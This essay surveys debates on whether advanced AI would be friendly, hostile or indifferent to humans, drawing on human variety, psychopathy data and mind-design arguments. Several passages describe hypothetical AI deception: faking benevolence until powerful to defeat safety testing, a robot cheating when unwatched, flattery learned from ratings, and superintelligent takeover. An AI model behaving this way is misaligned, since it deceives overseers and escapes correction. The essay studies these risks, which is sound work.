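# Whether advanced AI would be friendly, hostile or indifferent to humans, and what the variety of human character can tell us

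## What friendly, hostile and indifferent mean for an AI

Researchers in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, ask whether machines much more capable than people would care about human welfare, wish people ill, or give them no thought except where they are useful or in the way. Many people reason by analogy that since some humans are kind, some are cruel and most fall in between, advanced AIs might vary in the same way. Critics reply that all humans are variations on one kind of mind, which an AI need not share, so indifference is the most likely attitude. The words "friendly", "hostile" and "indifferent" come from relations between people, so they need some care when applied to a machine.

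### Superintelligence and its goals

Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. With those social skills, a superintelligence would understand what people want and fear, probably better than most people do. It could still be friendly, hostile or indifferent to them, since a good nurse and a swindler both need that kind of understanding.

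An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only as means. Someone may want money only to pay for a daughter's schooling, and want the schooling only for the daughter's sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applied this distinction to artificial agents, and it carries over easily from people. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) mentions calculating the decimals of pi as one arbitrary goal a machine might have. A machine with that final goal would want computers, electricity and land to put them on, though none of these is part of the goal. Saying that a machine "wants" something here is shorthand for saying that its choices tend to bring that thing about.

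### Attitude as a weight on human welfare

The three attitudes concern the place of human welfare among an agent's final goals. Suppose that an AI scores each of its options by adding what the option would do for its other goals, G, to what it would do for human welfare, H, after multiplying the second term by a weight w:

value of an option = G + w × H

A friendly AI gives a positive weight, w, to human welfare for its own sake. For an indifferent AI, w is zero, so people matter to it only as means or obstacles. For a hostile AI, w is negative, so it values harm to people as an end in itself.

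This simplification puts a machine's projects and human lives on one scale and uses a single weight for all people in all circumstances, whereas people usually care more for kin than for strangers and may refuse certain acts whatever the benefit. It also doesn't specify what H measures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* describes niceness as responding directly to the preferences of others, whose values then have "some sort of intrinsic weight". Preferences and welfare can diverge, as they do for a smoker who does not want to quit, and an AI could weigh one while neglecting the other. It could also weigh a poor proxy for either. MIRI gives the example of a superintelligence built to maximize human happiness, which might find it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Few people would want to live under that AI, even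 though it puts a positive weight on something close to human welfare.

The formula does not require an AI to feel anything. The weight describes how an agent chooses, much as a spectator might call a chess program aggressive after watching it play. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) described Aldous, a program that the psychologist John Loehlin wrote at the University of Texas. Aldous had three "emotions". Love made it signal approach, fear made it signal withdrawal, and anger made it signal attack. An operator could drastically change its personality by varying the intensity and probability of these responses, whether or not Aldous felt anything. Muehlhauser and Bostrom similarly argue that even a machine without consciousness could become vastly better than people at steering the future toward its goals.

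### Why attitude and effect come apart

What an AI does to people can differ from what it wants for them. In a hypothetical case, an AI can turn a region's farmland into computing sites, which would advance its own goals by 10 units and reduce human welfare by 100 units. A friendly AI that gives human welfare a weight of +0.5 values the conversion at 10 − 50 = −40 and leaves the farms alone. An indifferent AI values it at 10 and goes ahead. A hostile AI with a weight of −0.5 values it at 10 + 50 = 60 and also goes ahead. The farmers lose their land in both of these cases, and they couldn't tell from the loss alone whether the AI was indifferent or hostile.

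Now suppose the ground is poor for building, so the AI would lose 5 units from the conversion instead of gaining 10. The indifferent AI then has no reason to go through with it, but the hostile AI still does.

| Attitude | Weight w | AI gains 10, people lose 100 | AI loses 5, people lose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | +0.5 | 10 − 50 = −40, refuses | −5 − 50 = −55, refuses |
| Indifferent | 0 | 10, proceeds | −5, refuses |
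| Hostile | −0.5 | 10 + 50 = 60, proceeds | −5 + 50 = 45, proceeds |

Hostile and indifferent AIs therefore behave differently only when harming people, which here includes withholding help, brings the AI no gain. Suppose repairing a dam would earn the AI 10 units and people 100. The indifferent AI repairs it. The hostile AI counts people's gain as a loss of 50 to itself, so it gives up its own profit and lets the dam fail. People could bargain with an indifferent AI for as long as they had something to offer, but a hostile AI would also have to be compensated for whatever people gained from the bargain.

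An AI can count as friendly and still harm people, because the weight it needs to give their losses before it spares them is above zero. In the first version of the case, an AI refuses to take the farmland only if its weight is above 0.1, the ratio of its own gain to people's loss. At a weight of +0.05, which counts as friendly, taking the farmland still has a net value of 10 − 5 = 5 to the AI, so it goes ahead. A small positive weight protects people only when the AI's gain from harming them is small compared with their loss.

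An indifferent AI may also look friendly. If it relies on the region's farmers to maintain its power lines, ruining the farmers would damage its own goals, so it would treat them well while it needed them. MIRI argues that weak AIs with many different motivations could do best by faking benevolence until they were powerful, which would make safety testing very hard. An indifferent AI may also seem to hate people, even though it gives their welfare no weight, positive or negative. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect that a superintelligence seeking resources would recognize that people do not want to give theirs up, and would treat them as a threat to its plans.

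Older texts do not always use the words this way. MIRI defines a "Friendly AI" by its results, as one that has a good effect on humanity. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, applies "Unfriendly" to a superintelligence that might destroy humans "not out of hostility, but as a side effect" of something else. In this sense, "Unfriendly" covers both hostile and indifferent systems and, read strictly, a benevolent system that does harm by mistake.

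### How present-day AIs come by their dispositions

Developers do not set w directly in a modern AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their dispositions in two stages of training. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a very large body of mostly human text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text in the voice of many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers shape this model into an assistant. They typically train it on sample conversations, have people or other models score its answers, and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also reward it for completing tasks that a program can check,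 such as writing code that passes a test. Whatever weight the finished model puts on human welfare results from both stages, and its developers have to infer it, mostly from what the model does.

### Origins of the question

The worry predates this technology by decades. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote Alan Turing, who thought that once machines started to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In this remark Turing was describing the machines' power, and he didn't say what they would want.

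Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to the question of attitude in 1970, when Darrach interviewed him for a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find its own way around obstacles. The article quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him on this forecast. It also quotes his warning that people might never regain control once computers had it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark became famous, but it reveals little about attitude, because an owner may love a dog or merely find it amusing, and only love is a positive weight. Darrach's own explanation of the danger was closer to the later debate. He suggested that an autonomous computer might write a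 program that overrode its ethical instructions, and that there "need be no question of computer malice" in that.

The term "friendly AI" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the organization now called MIRI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, an April 2001 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled starting a small subpaper under that name the previous September. In the book-length version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", already treating an uncaring AI as a danger distinct from a malevolent one. In a shorter article, *What is Friendly AI?*, Yudkowsky contrasts AIs with people, whose innate nature others have to deal with as it is, while an AI's designers have to build its nature.

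In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom presented the idea to general readers in *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. Borrowing a line from Yudkowsky, they wrote that a superintelligent machine "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but that people could still hope to influence its goals because people would create it. They did not want to copy present-day values into the machine, pointing out that if the ancient Greeks had done so, their machines would have preserved a morality that accepted slavery. One alternative they suggested was to give machines a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser.

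In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, a reply that appeared online in 2019, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) criticised that procedure. They doubted that anyone could program a machine to reason about what people would value under ideal conditions. They argued that the list of conditions to specify has no end, that nobody can spell out the better values in advance, and that it is unclear why the conditions should lead to those values at all. These objections concern the procedure for making an AI friendly, so they would not apply to an AI that came to have a positive weight in some other way.

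*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) returns to Minsky's pets and argues that even a completely benevolent AI would be objectionable. Sparrow draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A superintelligence would have that power at any value of w. If Sparrow is right, the machine's attitude would determine how well people lived under it, but not whether they were free.

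### Where the positions part

People who disagree about the danger from AI mostly agree about what would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned values. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but two of their recurring arguments bear directly on whether AI would be friendly, hostile or indifferent. Some optimists held that AI lacks the drives that would motivate harm, because people design it and it does not evolve. Some pessimists expected a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, which would make it indifferent.

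Positions on an AI's attitude to humans also differ over what produces a mind's motives. Those who argue from human variety treat the range from kindness to cruelty as evidence about minds in general. Their critics treat it as evidence about a single mind design, meaning the architecture and formative process that determine which motives a mind can have. The case for indifference relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Its proponents disagree with those who expect friendliness about whether anything in an AI's origins would make w, the weight it gives to human welfare, positive, and about whether a very small positive weight would be enough to spare people. The case for hostility depends on whether training, conflict or human misuse could make the weight negative. On a newer view, AIs take their characters from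 human writing, and people dispute how deep such characters go and whether they would last as the systems grow more capable. People also disagree about whether humans need an AI with human values, or could live well alongside one that cared about them but otherwise wanted things they would find strange.

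## The argument that AIs will vary as people do

People who expect a mixture of good and bad AIs usually reason from the mixture they already know. The argument from human variety has four premises:

1. Humans are the only advanced general intelligences that anyone has observed.
2. Human dispositions range from self-sacrificing to cruel.
3. An advanced AI would be another general intelligence.
4. Without a specific reason to think otherwise, people should expect new members of a kind to vary roughly as the known members do.

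The conclusion is that the attitudes of advanced AIs will range from friendly to hostile.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. People reason this way every day. A doctor expects a patient from a country she has never visited to have blood pressure in the usual human range, and she is nearly always right. She would be wrong about a giraffe, whose blood pressure is about twice as high. Critics think an AI is more like the giraffe, because all humans share one mind design that an AI may not share.

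The argument is strongest when it focuses on intelligence. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls human minds "our only real model of general intelligence" and notes how little the ethics of brilliant scientists have in common. His examples include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. If great intelligence pushed minds toward a single attitude, these men should have been more alike. So greater intelligence is not, by itself, a reason to expect AIs to vary less than people do. However, Armstrong uses the same observation to defend a form of the orthogonality thesis, which is the starting point of the case for indifference.

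The argument also implies that anyone who predicts one attitude for all AIs bears the burden of proof. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects a ruthless superintelligence by default, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he has an imaginary optimist raise this objection. The optimist says ruthlessness is "a very specific and strange thing to expect", given the humans and language models we can already observe.

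There are four versions of the argument, and they differ in why AIs should resemble people at all.

### AIs as a further population of people

The most literal version of the argument treats AIs as a new generation. In his 2026 essay *Silicon Children*, Mike Wolf compares aligning an AI to raising a child and says that parents accept the risk: "Some become saints. Some become psychopaths." A Lifeboat Foundation post similarly says that children may make their parents proud or become master criminals, and that AI designers face the same problem of free will. The post applies this only to conscious machines and assumes that people could easily keep an unconscious one within bounds.

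Others think of AIs as humanity's children and expect them to turn out well. According to the Foresight Institute's post *Mind Children*, the task is to work out "how to make good people and good societies of them". The post traces the idea to a book of the same name by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposes placing AIs in childlike robot bodies and fostering them in human homes. He writes that people have raised many generations tougher and smarter than themselves, and that 99% of the time the children do not rise up and call for the death of all humans.

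In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants". The blog On Memetics later quoted and criticised the passage. As Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reasoning in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit mass murder or theft, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he sees no reason for the extra fear.

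This version works only if whatever forms an AI's character resembles what forms a person's. Upbringing shapes a child who already has human emotions. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that biological descendants will stay within the range of a human mind, while digital minds have no such tendency by default. The Foresight Institute post concedes a similar objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, who thought an AI might not care about an invitation to join society. It answers that joining would be so advantageous that AIs would have no other rational choice. That may be true, but it no longer relies on the analogy with children, since an indifferent AI could join for the same reason.

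AIs would also have to be separate individuals. Human variety comes from billions of people, each with their own genes and history, whereas a company can run one trained model in millions of conversations at once. Those copies have the same underlying dispositions, so for this argument they are closer to one person than to a million. Brin recognises the difficulty in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, which proposes incentives for AIs to form "discretely defined, separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength". In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), Brin still counts child-rearing as a useful tool but gives more attention to competition in which AIs hold one another accountable.

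A related view holds that AIs will vary because their owners do. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "most humans are good" and that humanity collectively keeps the bad ones in check, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. Musk wanted AI to be an extension of individual human will. Elektor Magazine concluded that such AI would be "just as good for humanity and just as bad for humanity" as people now are for each other. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that this assumes people can control the machine. An AI would take on its owner's character only if the owner knew how to pass it on, and a developer who meant no harm but skipped the testing might produce an AI with no concern for humans.

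### Humanity as a sample of intelligent minds

Another version of the argument treats humans as the available evidence about what intelligence is like. It doesn't require any kinship between AIs and people, so it would apply equally to aliens. Brin remarks that "we know only one example of intelligent life in the universe", and he favours approaches to AI that retrace at least part of the path that produced it. Some people go further and suppose that any complex mind in a rich environment develops a messy network of drives, so that pure ruthlessness would be a rare pathology in machines, as it is in people.

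The argument requires humans to be typical of intelligent minds in their motives as well as their abilities. A large human population does not establish that, because adding more people does not show how other kinds of mind differ from them. Opponents think the argument is appealing because of a failure of imagination. The LessWrong page *Mind design space wide* describes an instinct to picture AIs as a "weird tribe that lives across the river" and to wonder about their customs. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes traces the belief that kindness is natural, along with other intuitions, to human social instincts.

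Some people who welcome variety among AIs do not expect it to follow the human pattern. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* imagines a range from "Close AIs", which think more or less as people do, to "Far AIs", whose thinking people could not understand. Some Close AIs might find their purpose in raising human consciousness. For Far AIs, the essay recommends "appropriate safeguards on their disposition towards humans", so it does not seem to assume that they would be friendly.

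### Resemblance through learning from people

An AI might also resemble people because it learned from them. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz reports that Hanson, debating the AI researcher Katja Grace, argued that AI would probably inherit many human values. Hanson said that products sell better if they act as though they share their customers' values. He compared this to the way adults press children to act as though they have the right values, which the children eventually acquire.

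Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people's values differ even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. If people also learn much of their morality from examples, their differences come from a process similar to AI training. The gap between an AI's values and the ones its training aimed at might then be about as large as the ordinary gap between two people. More data would make it smaller. Grace gives two reasons it could be larger. Any finite set of examples leaves room for a wrong fit, and training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share the intended values, in which case the gap could be almost any size.

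This is the most plausible version of the argument for current systems, which learn from human text. But it doesn't support expecting the full range of human character. An AI that aims at kindness and falls short by as much as people ordinarily do might be stingy or self-righteous without being cruel. The argument also requires training to instil motives as well as behaviour, and Hanson's phrase "act like they have our values" leaves open whether it does.

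### Cruel AIs because there are cruel people

The pessimistic version of the argument is that some people are cruel, so some AIs will be too. Wolf's reference to psychopaths and the Lifeboat Foundation's reference to master criminals both imply this, although Wolf thinks the risk is worth taking. This is a weaker claim than the other versions make, because a few cruel AIs among thousands would make it true.

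Armstrong gives the best support for this argument. One conceivable way to make an AI is to copy a particular person's brain into a computer, and the copy would have that person's goals. He infers that people could build an AI with any goal that even one human has ever had, however pathological. Humans have included saints and serial killers, so an AI with the motives of either is possible. To predict that AIs will vary this way, one must also assume that somebody would build a cruel one on purpose, or that ordinary training would sometimes produce one by accident.

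### How wide the human range is

Economists have measured generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money and lets that person decide how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis covered more than a hundred such experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, but individuals varied widely. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave all of it.

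A dictator who gives nothing may still care about the stranger. Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar, so someone who valued a stranger's dollar half as much as their own would keep everything. Equal splits are hard to explain with a single weight on the stranger's money, and are probably due partly to a norm of fairness.

Psychopathy is at the other end of the range. It is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse and an inability to love. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of people outside prisons and clinics, with 16 samples and 11,497 participants. The strictest measure was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater uses an interview and case files to score 20 items. Total scores range from 0 to 40, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is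 30.

| Group or measure | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

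Single samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The high figure for organisations comes from only three studies with 668 people. Much of the variation reflects how researchers define psychopathy. A follow-up study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, makes the same point in its subtitle, "Definitions and measurements matter". Among North American prisoners, about 16% of men and 10% of women reach the PCL-R threshold for psychopathy.

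These figures mostly describe callousness, which is closer to indifference than to hostility. A person without remorse may hurt others for money and otherwise leave them alone. Cruelty for its own sake is a different trait, and people without a disorder can have it too. Armstrong's survey of human motives includes the many people who used to enjoy public torture and executions.

Behaviour geneticists estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people by comparing relatives, for instance by checking whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. In a 2015 meta-analysis with more than 100,000 participants, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko attributed about 40% of the differences in personality to genetic differences and the rest to environment, which in such studies includes measurement error. This complicates the comparison between AI training and human upbringing,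 since a sizeable part of human variety does not come from learning. An AI could still pick up some of that variety from human writing, because people of every temperament write.

Heritability describes differences between people, not the traits they share, so the 60% attributed to environment does not mean that upbringing creates 60% of a person's kindness. Genes give almost everyone ten fingers, but most differences in finger number among adults come from accidents. A capacity for sympathy that nearly all humans inherit would likewise barely show up in these studies. Byrnes suspects that something of this kind in human brains makes people tend to be nice to friends and family. Byrnes is interested in certain personality disorders because, on this theory, it does not work normally in people who have them.

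### How much one person varies

A person's character does not determine what they will do. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk, and placed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway along the route. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

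Dictators also respond to small changes in the rules. When the procedure prevents even the experimenter from knowing who gave what, giving falls by about half. Engel found no significant effect from letting dictators take the stranger's money as well as give. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and confirmed most of Engel's results, but found that the option to take reduces giving. Some apparent generosity therefore depends on who is watching and which choices are available.

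A person's character shows in how they behave on average over time. William Fleeson had students report on their own behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. In 2001 he wrote that a typical student was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, sometimes warm and sometimes cold, but each student's average stayed stable from one week to the next. If AIs resembled people in this respect, a single AI would be kinder in some circumstances than in others, and a test in one setting would be weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

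### What follows if the argument is sound

If the argument is right, we should expect AIs to vary somewhat in their attitudes to people, with a few that care about them and a few that wish them harm. This is more specific than the claim that AIs will differ from one another. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a thousand AIs could "all care about slightly different weird ends". Such AIs might want very different things and still all give no weight to human welfare. Predicting that some AIs will be kind and others cruel requires a reason to think that concern for people, in particular, would vary.

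The argument gives no reason to expect friendly and hostile characters in the same proportions among AIs as among people. The human mixture came from evolution and from how societies raise and restrain their members, whereas a handful of developers decide which AIs to train and release. Armstrong expects their methods to "focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". Success could make AIs kinder on average than people, while a shared mistake could make nearly all of them worse. Even if the human proportions carried over, nobody knows them precisely. Among a thousand AIs, the PCL-R estimate would imply 12 psychopaths and the estimate from other instruments 54. Brin's 99% would leave ten AIs that turned on humanity, and whether the other 990 could stop them is a separate question.

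Human conduct is an even poorer guide to what an AI would do with great power, because people nearly always act among rough equals. Grace notes that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because it would not be in their interests, and that incentives would probably restrain a more capable creature less. The nearest comparison is with rulers who had unusual power. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned, soldiers cut off workers' hands to enforce rubber quotas. Some colonial governors elsewhere were far less brutal, so the character of the person in charge made a difference. But Leopold still needed soldiers, customers and the tolerance of other governments, and in 1908 public outrage forced him to hand the colony over to the Belgian state. A superintelligence might need none of these, and no human has ever been in that position.

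## The objection that people share one mind design

In premise 4 of the argument from human variety, people serve as a sample from which we can learn how intelligent minds vary. The main objection is that this sample is much smaller than it looks. Sexual reproduction gives nearly every member of a species the same complex mental machinery. A saint and a murderer therefore differ mostly in how their shared parts are set, and an AI might not have those parts at all.

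### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides make the biological case in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). The female reproductive system takes thousands of genes to build, and a child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If only some people carried the genes for a complex organ, this shuffling would break up the set in every generation, and most children would inherit pieces that didn't work together. A complex organ can therefore last only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason why the mind's machinery should be different.

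*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in which an organ needs six genes, and each is carried independently by 10% of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The genes are so rarely useful together that selection does not favour them. Complex organs have to evolve piece by piece. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everyone has it, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful and spreads too. At any moment relatively few genes still vary, so one bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

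A species can still contain two different kinds of body. Men and women carry almost all the same genes, including the ones for building the other sex's organs, and a gene on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active. In ants, diet can determine whether a female grows into a worker or a queen. Every individual has the instructions for both types, so shuffling genes during reproduction cannot break up either set.

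People do differ genetically, and Tooby and Cosmides think the main reason is disease. Germs that have adapted to one person's proteins thrive in anyone else with the same proteins, so it helps to be chemically unlike one's relatives and neighbours. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built in wood, brick and stone. Termites could eat only the wooden one. As a side effect, this chemical variety slightly raises or lowers the brain's settings. Everyone may have the same machinery for aggression, for example, but some people have a "shorter fuse".

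Circumstances can change the settings too. A child who is bullied for being passive may become quick to fight, but the same child might have stayed peaceful in a place that punished fighting. If the circumstances last for years, the trait may too. On this account, much of the variety in human character comes from one design responding to different lives.

### How strict the rule is

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that he had overstated the rule. One pointed out that gene B can start to spread when only 20% of the population has gene A, provided B does no harm to people without A. Selection for B would be a fifth as strong as if everyone had A, but that may be enough.

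Another objection is that selection sometimes preserves alternative designs. In a standard model from evolutionary game theory, hawks escalate fights and doves back down. Hawks do well when most of their opponents are doves and badly when most are hawks, so neither type eliminates the other. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a single genetic switch could select between two such personalities. They expect this to be rare in people, because a switch commits someone at conception to a strategy that may not suit the world they grow up in. Some evolutionary psychologists have suggested that psychopathy is such a type, which succeeds only while it is rare enough that other people are not on their guard. The evidence for this is weak. If it were true, humanity would still contain only two social designs.

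The psychological unity of humans limits what their differences in character can reveal about minds that did not come from human genes, but those differences still matter to people. Someone choosing a babysitter, for example, cares a great deal about how easily a candidate loses their temper, and very little about the fact that all the candidates have an amygdala.

It also gives a reason to expect AIs to vary more deeply than people do. In a reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky noted that the rule does not hold for human artifacts, because a designer can change many parts at once. An engineer who redesigns a car's engine can redesign everything that connects to it at the same time. Two AIs could therefore differ in basic structure, which two healthy people of the same sex and age almost never do.

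### The space of possible minds

Researchers often describe this wider variety as a space in which each point is a possible mind. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed mapping it in a 1984 paper, *The structure of the space of possible minds*. Ball (2022) writes in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without, and to compare in detail what different systems can do. Sloman expected many gaps and many extremes, and wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy." If there are such gaps, we can't work out the attitudes of other minds by extrapolating from the range between kind and cruel people. Sloman still included human differences, and his list of kinds of mind began with those between individual adults, between adults and infants, and between cultures.

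The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a program that a number can represent. He proves that there are infinitely many minds by copying a mind whose favourite number is N, changing the favourite number to N + 1, and repeating. The proof is sound, but every mind in the series could be equally kind, so the number of possible minds has little bearing on their motives. His comparison of humans with other possible minds is more relevant. He calls human minds "very homogeneous" in both their bodies and their brains, and considers the differences between them trivial compared with the full range. That range includes systems with no final goals and systems whose goals change at random. It would be hard to describe either kind as consistently friendly, hostile or indifferent.

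Yampolskiy also reproduces a map that Yudkowsky had described. A tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one around it holds all biological life, and the rest of a huge area is for minds in general. Nobody measured the distances on this map, so it illustrates the claim without supporting it. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if designing a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A statement about every possible mind then has that many chances to be false, while a statement that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. This counts equally against the claim that all AIs must be kind and the claim that none can be. It doesn't establish what most possible minds, or the ones people build, would be like.

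### One design instead of eight billion

The objection can be put as a statistical question. Suppose the human mind design is "kind", meaning that most minds built on it care at least a little about others for their own sake. How likely is the next design to be kind? All numbers in this section are illustrative.

The answer depends on a prior, which is a view about how common kind designs are before seeing any. One convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, works like a tally of imaginary past cases. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every possible share of kind designs as equally likely. It behaves as though someone had already seen one kind design and one unkind one. Beta(1, 99) is more sceptical and behaves as though someone had seen one kind design and 99 unkind ones. Starting from Beta(a, b) and then observing n designs, all of them kind, the chance that the next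 is kind is

(a + n) / (a + b + n)

With a single observed design, the uniform prior gives 2/3 and the sceptical prior gives 2/101, or about 2%.

| Independent designs observed, all kind | Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical prior, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 2% |
| 10 | 92% | 10% |
| 98 | 99% | 50% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If eight billion people were eight billion independent draws, the prior would hardly matter, and even a sceptic would end up nearly certain that the next mind would be kind. But the estimate depends mostly on the prior if people count as a single draw, and a sceptic would need to see 98 kind designs in a row to reach even odds. Treating psychopathy as a second, unkind design would lower the uniform-prior estimate from 2/3 to 1/2 and leave the sceptic's at about 2%. Adding chimpanzees and cats would not help much either,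 because they and people inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors.

The calculation treats human and AI designs as draws from the same urn, but evolution produced the human design and companies produce the AI ones. We might therefore learn even less about AIs from the human case than from a single fair draw. But companies train their models on human writing, so we could instead learn much more. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know what makes people kind and whether AI training supplies it.

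### What an AI might lack

In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, compares the pressures that formed animals with those that form language models. Animals had to survive and reproduce in a dangerous world, which left them with fear, anger and strong drives for status and dominance. Social animals also use a lot of brainpower to form bonds and alliances and work out what others are thinking. Language models are shaped mostly by imitating human text. Further training rewards them for solving set problems, and companies test versions on the public and keep the ones that bring users back, which encourages flattery. Karpathy sums this up as "commercial evolution". He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, although a muddled one, because the models have absorbed so much human-made material.

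Karpathy's contrast is an informal sketch, and he guesses at models' drives from how companies train them. The contrast applies to bad motives as much as good ones, because a system that never lived in a tribe had no need to evolve sympathy, spite or a love of dominance. If it has any of these, it probably got them by imitation.

Byrnes is more specific about the missing part. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), he attributes much of human decency to what he calls "Approval Reward". He thinks the brain learns partly by reinforcement, repeating whatever leads to internal reward signals. Eating when hungry produces such a signal, and so does the approval of other people. When a man and his friend Zoe are paying attention to each other and she seems pleased, he feels good. The effect then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent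 and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes thinks this is why people take pride in following rules that nobody is there to enforce.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward responds only to what the machine does, whereas the human reward also responds to what a person is thinking. A man can feel ashamed of a wish that he never acts on. Someone saving up for a car feels a little pride with every deposit because he imagines his friends admiring the plan. Suppose instead that a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees the robot follow a rule. Byrnes predicts that the robot would come to want her to notice it following the rule, and would cheat whenever it could do so unseen. The flattery that Karpathy describes looks more like a result of the robot's kind of training than the human kind, since companies reward the models for ratings they actually receive.

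Byrnes is confident that AIs built mainly on reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it in. He says that nobody knows how to do that, and that an AI would not grow up with a human body in a human society. He is much less sure about language models, which imitate people and so partly behave as if they cared about approval. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down in more capable models, and Byrnes writes "Beats me" on the question of who is right. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI, so the answer matters less to him than to most people. The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is still a hypothesis, and the story of the robot is a prediction, not an experimental result.

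Psychopathy gives some idea of what happens when such a drive is weak. Byrnes thinks that concern for approval is one of the things that separate most people from sociopaths, who still learn to speak, hold jobs and carry out plans. If he is right, a mind can be intelligent without much of this drive, so we can't assume that every intelligent mind has it.

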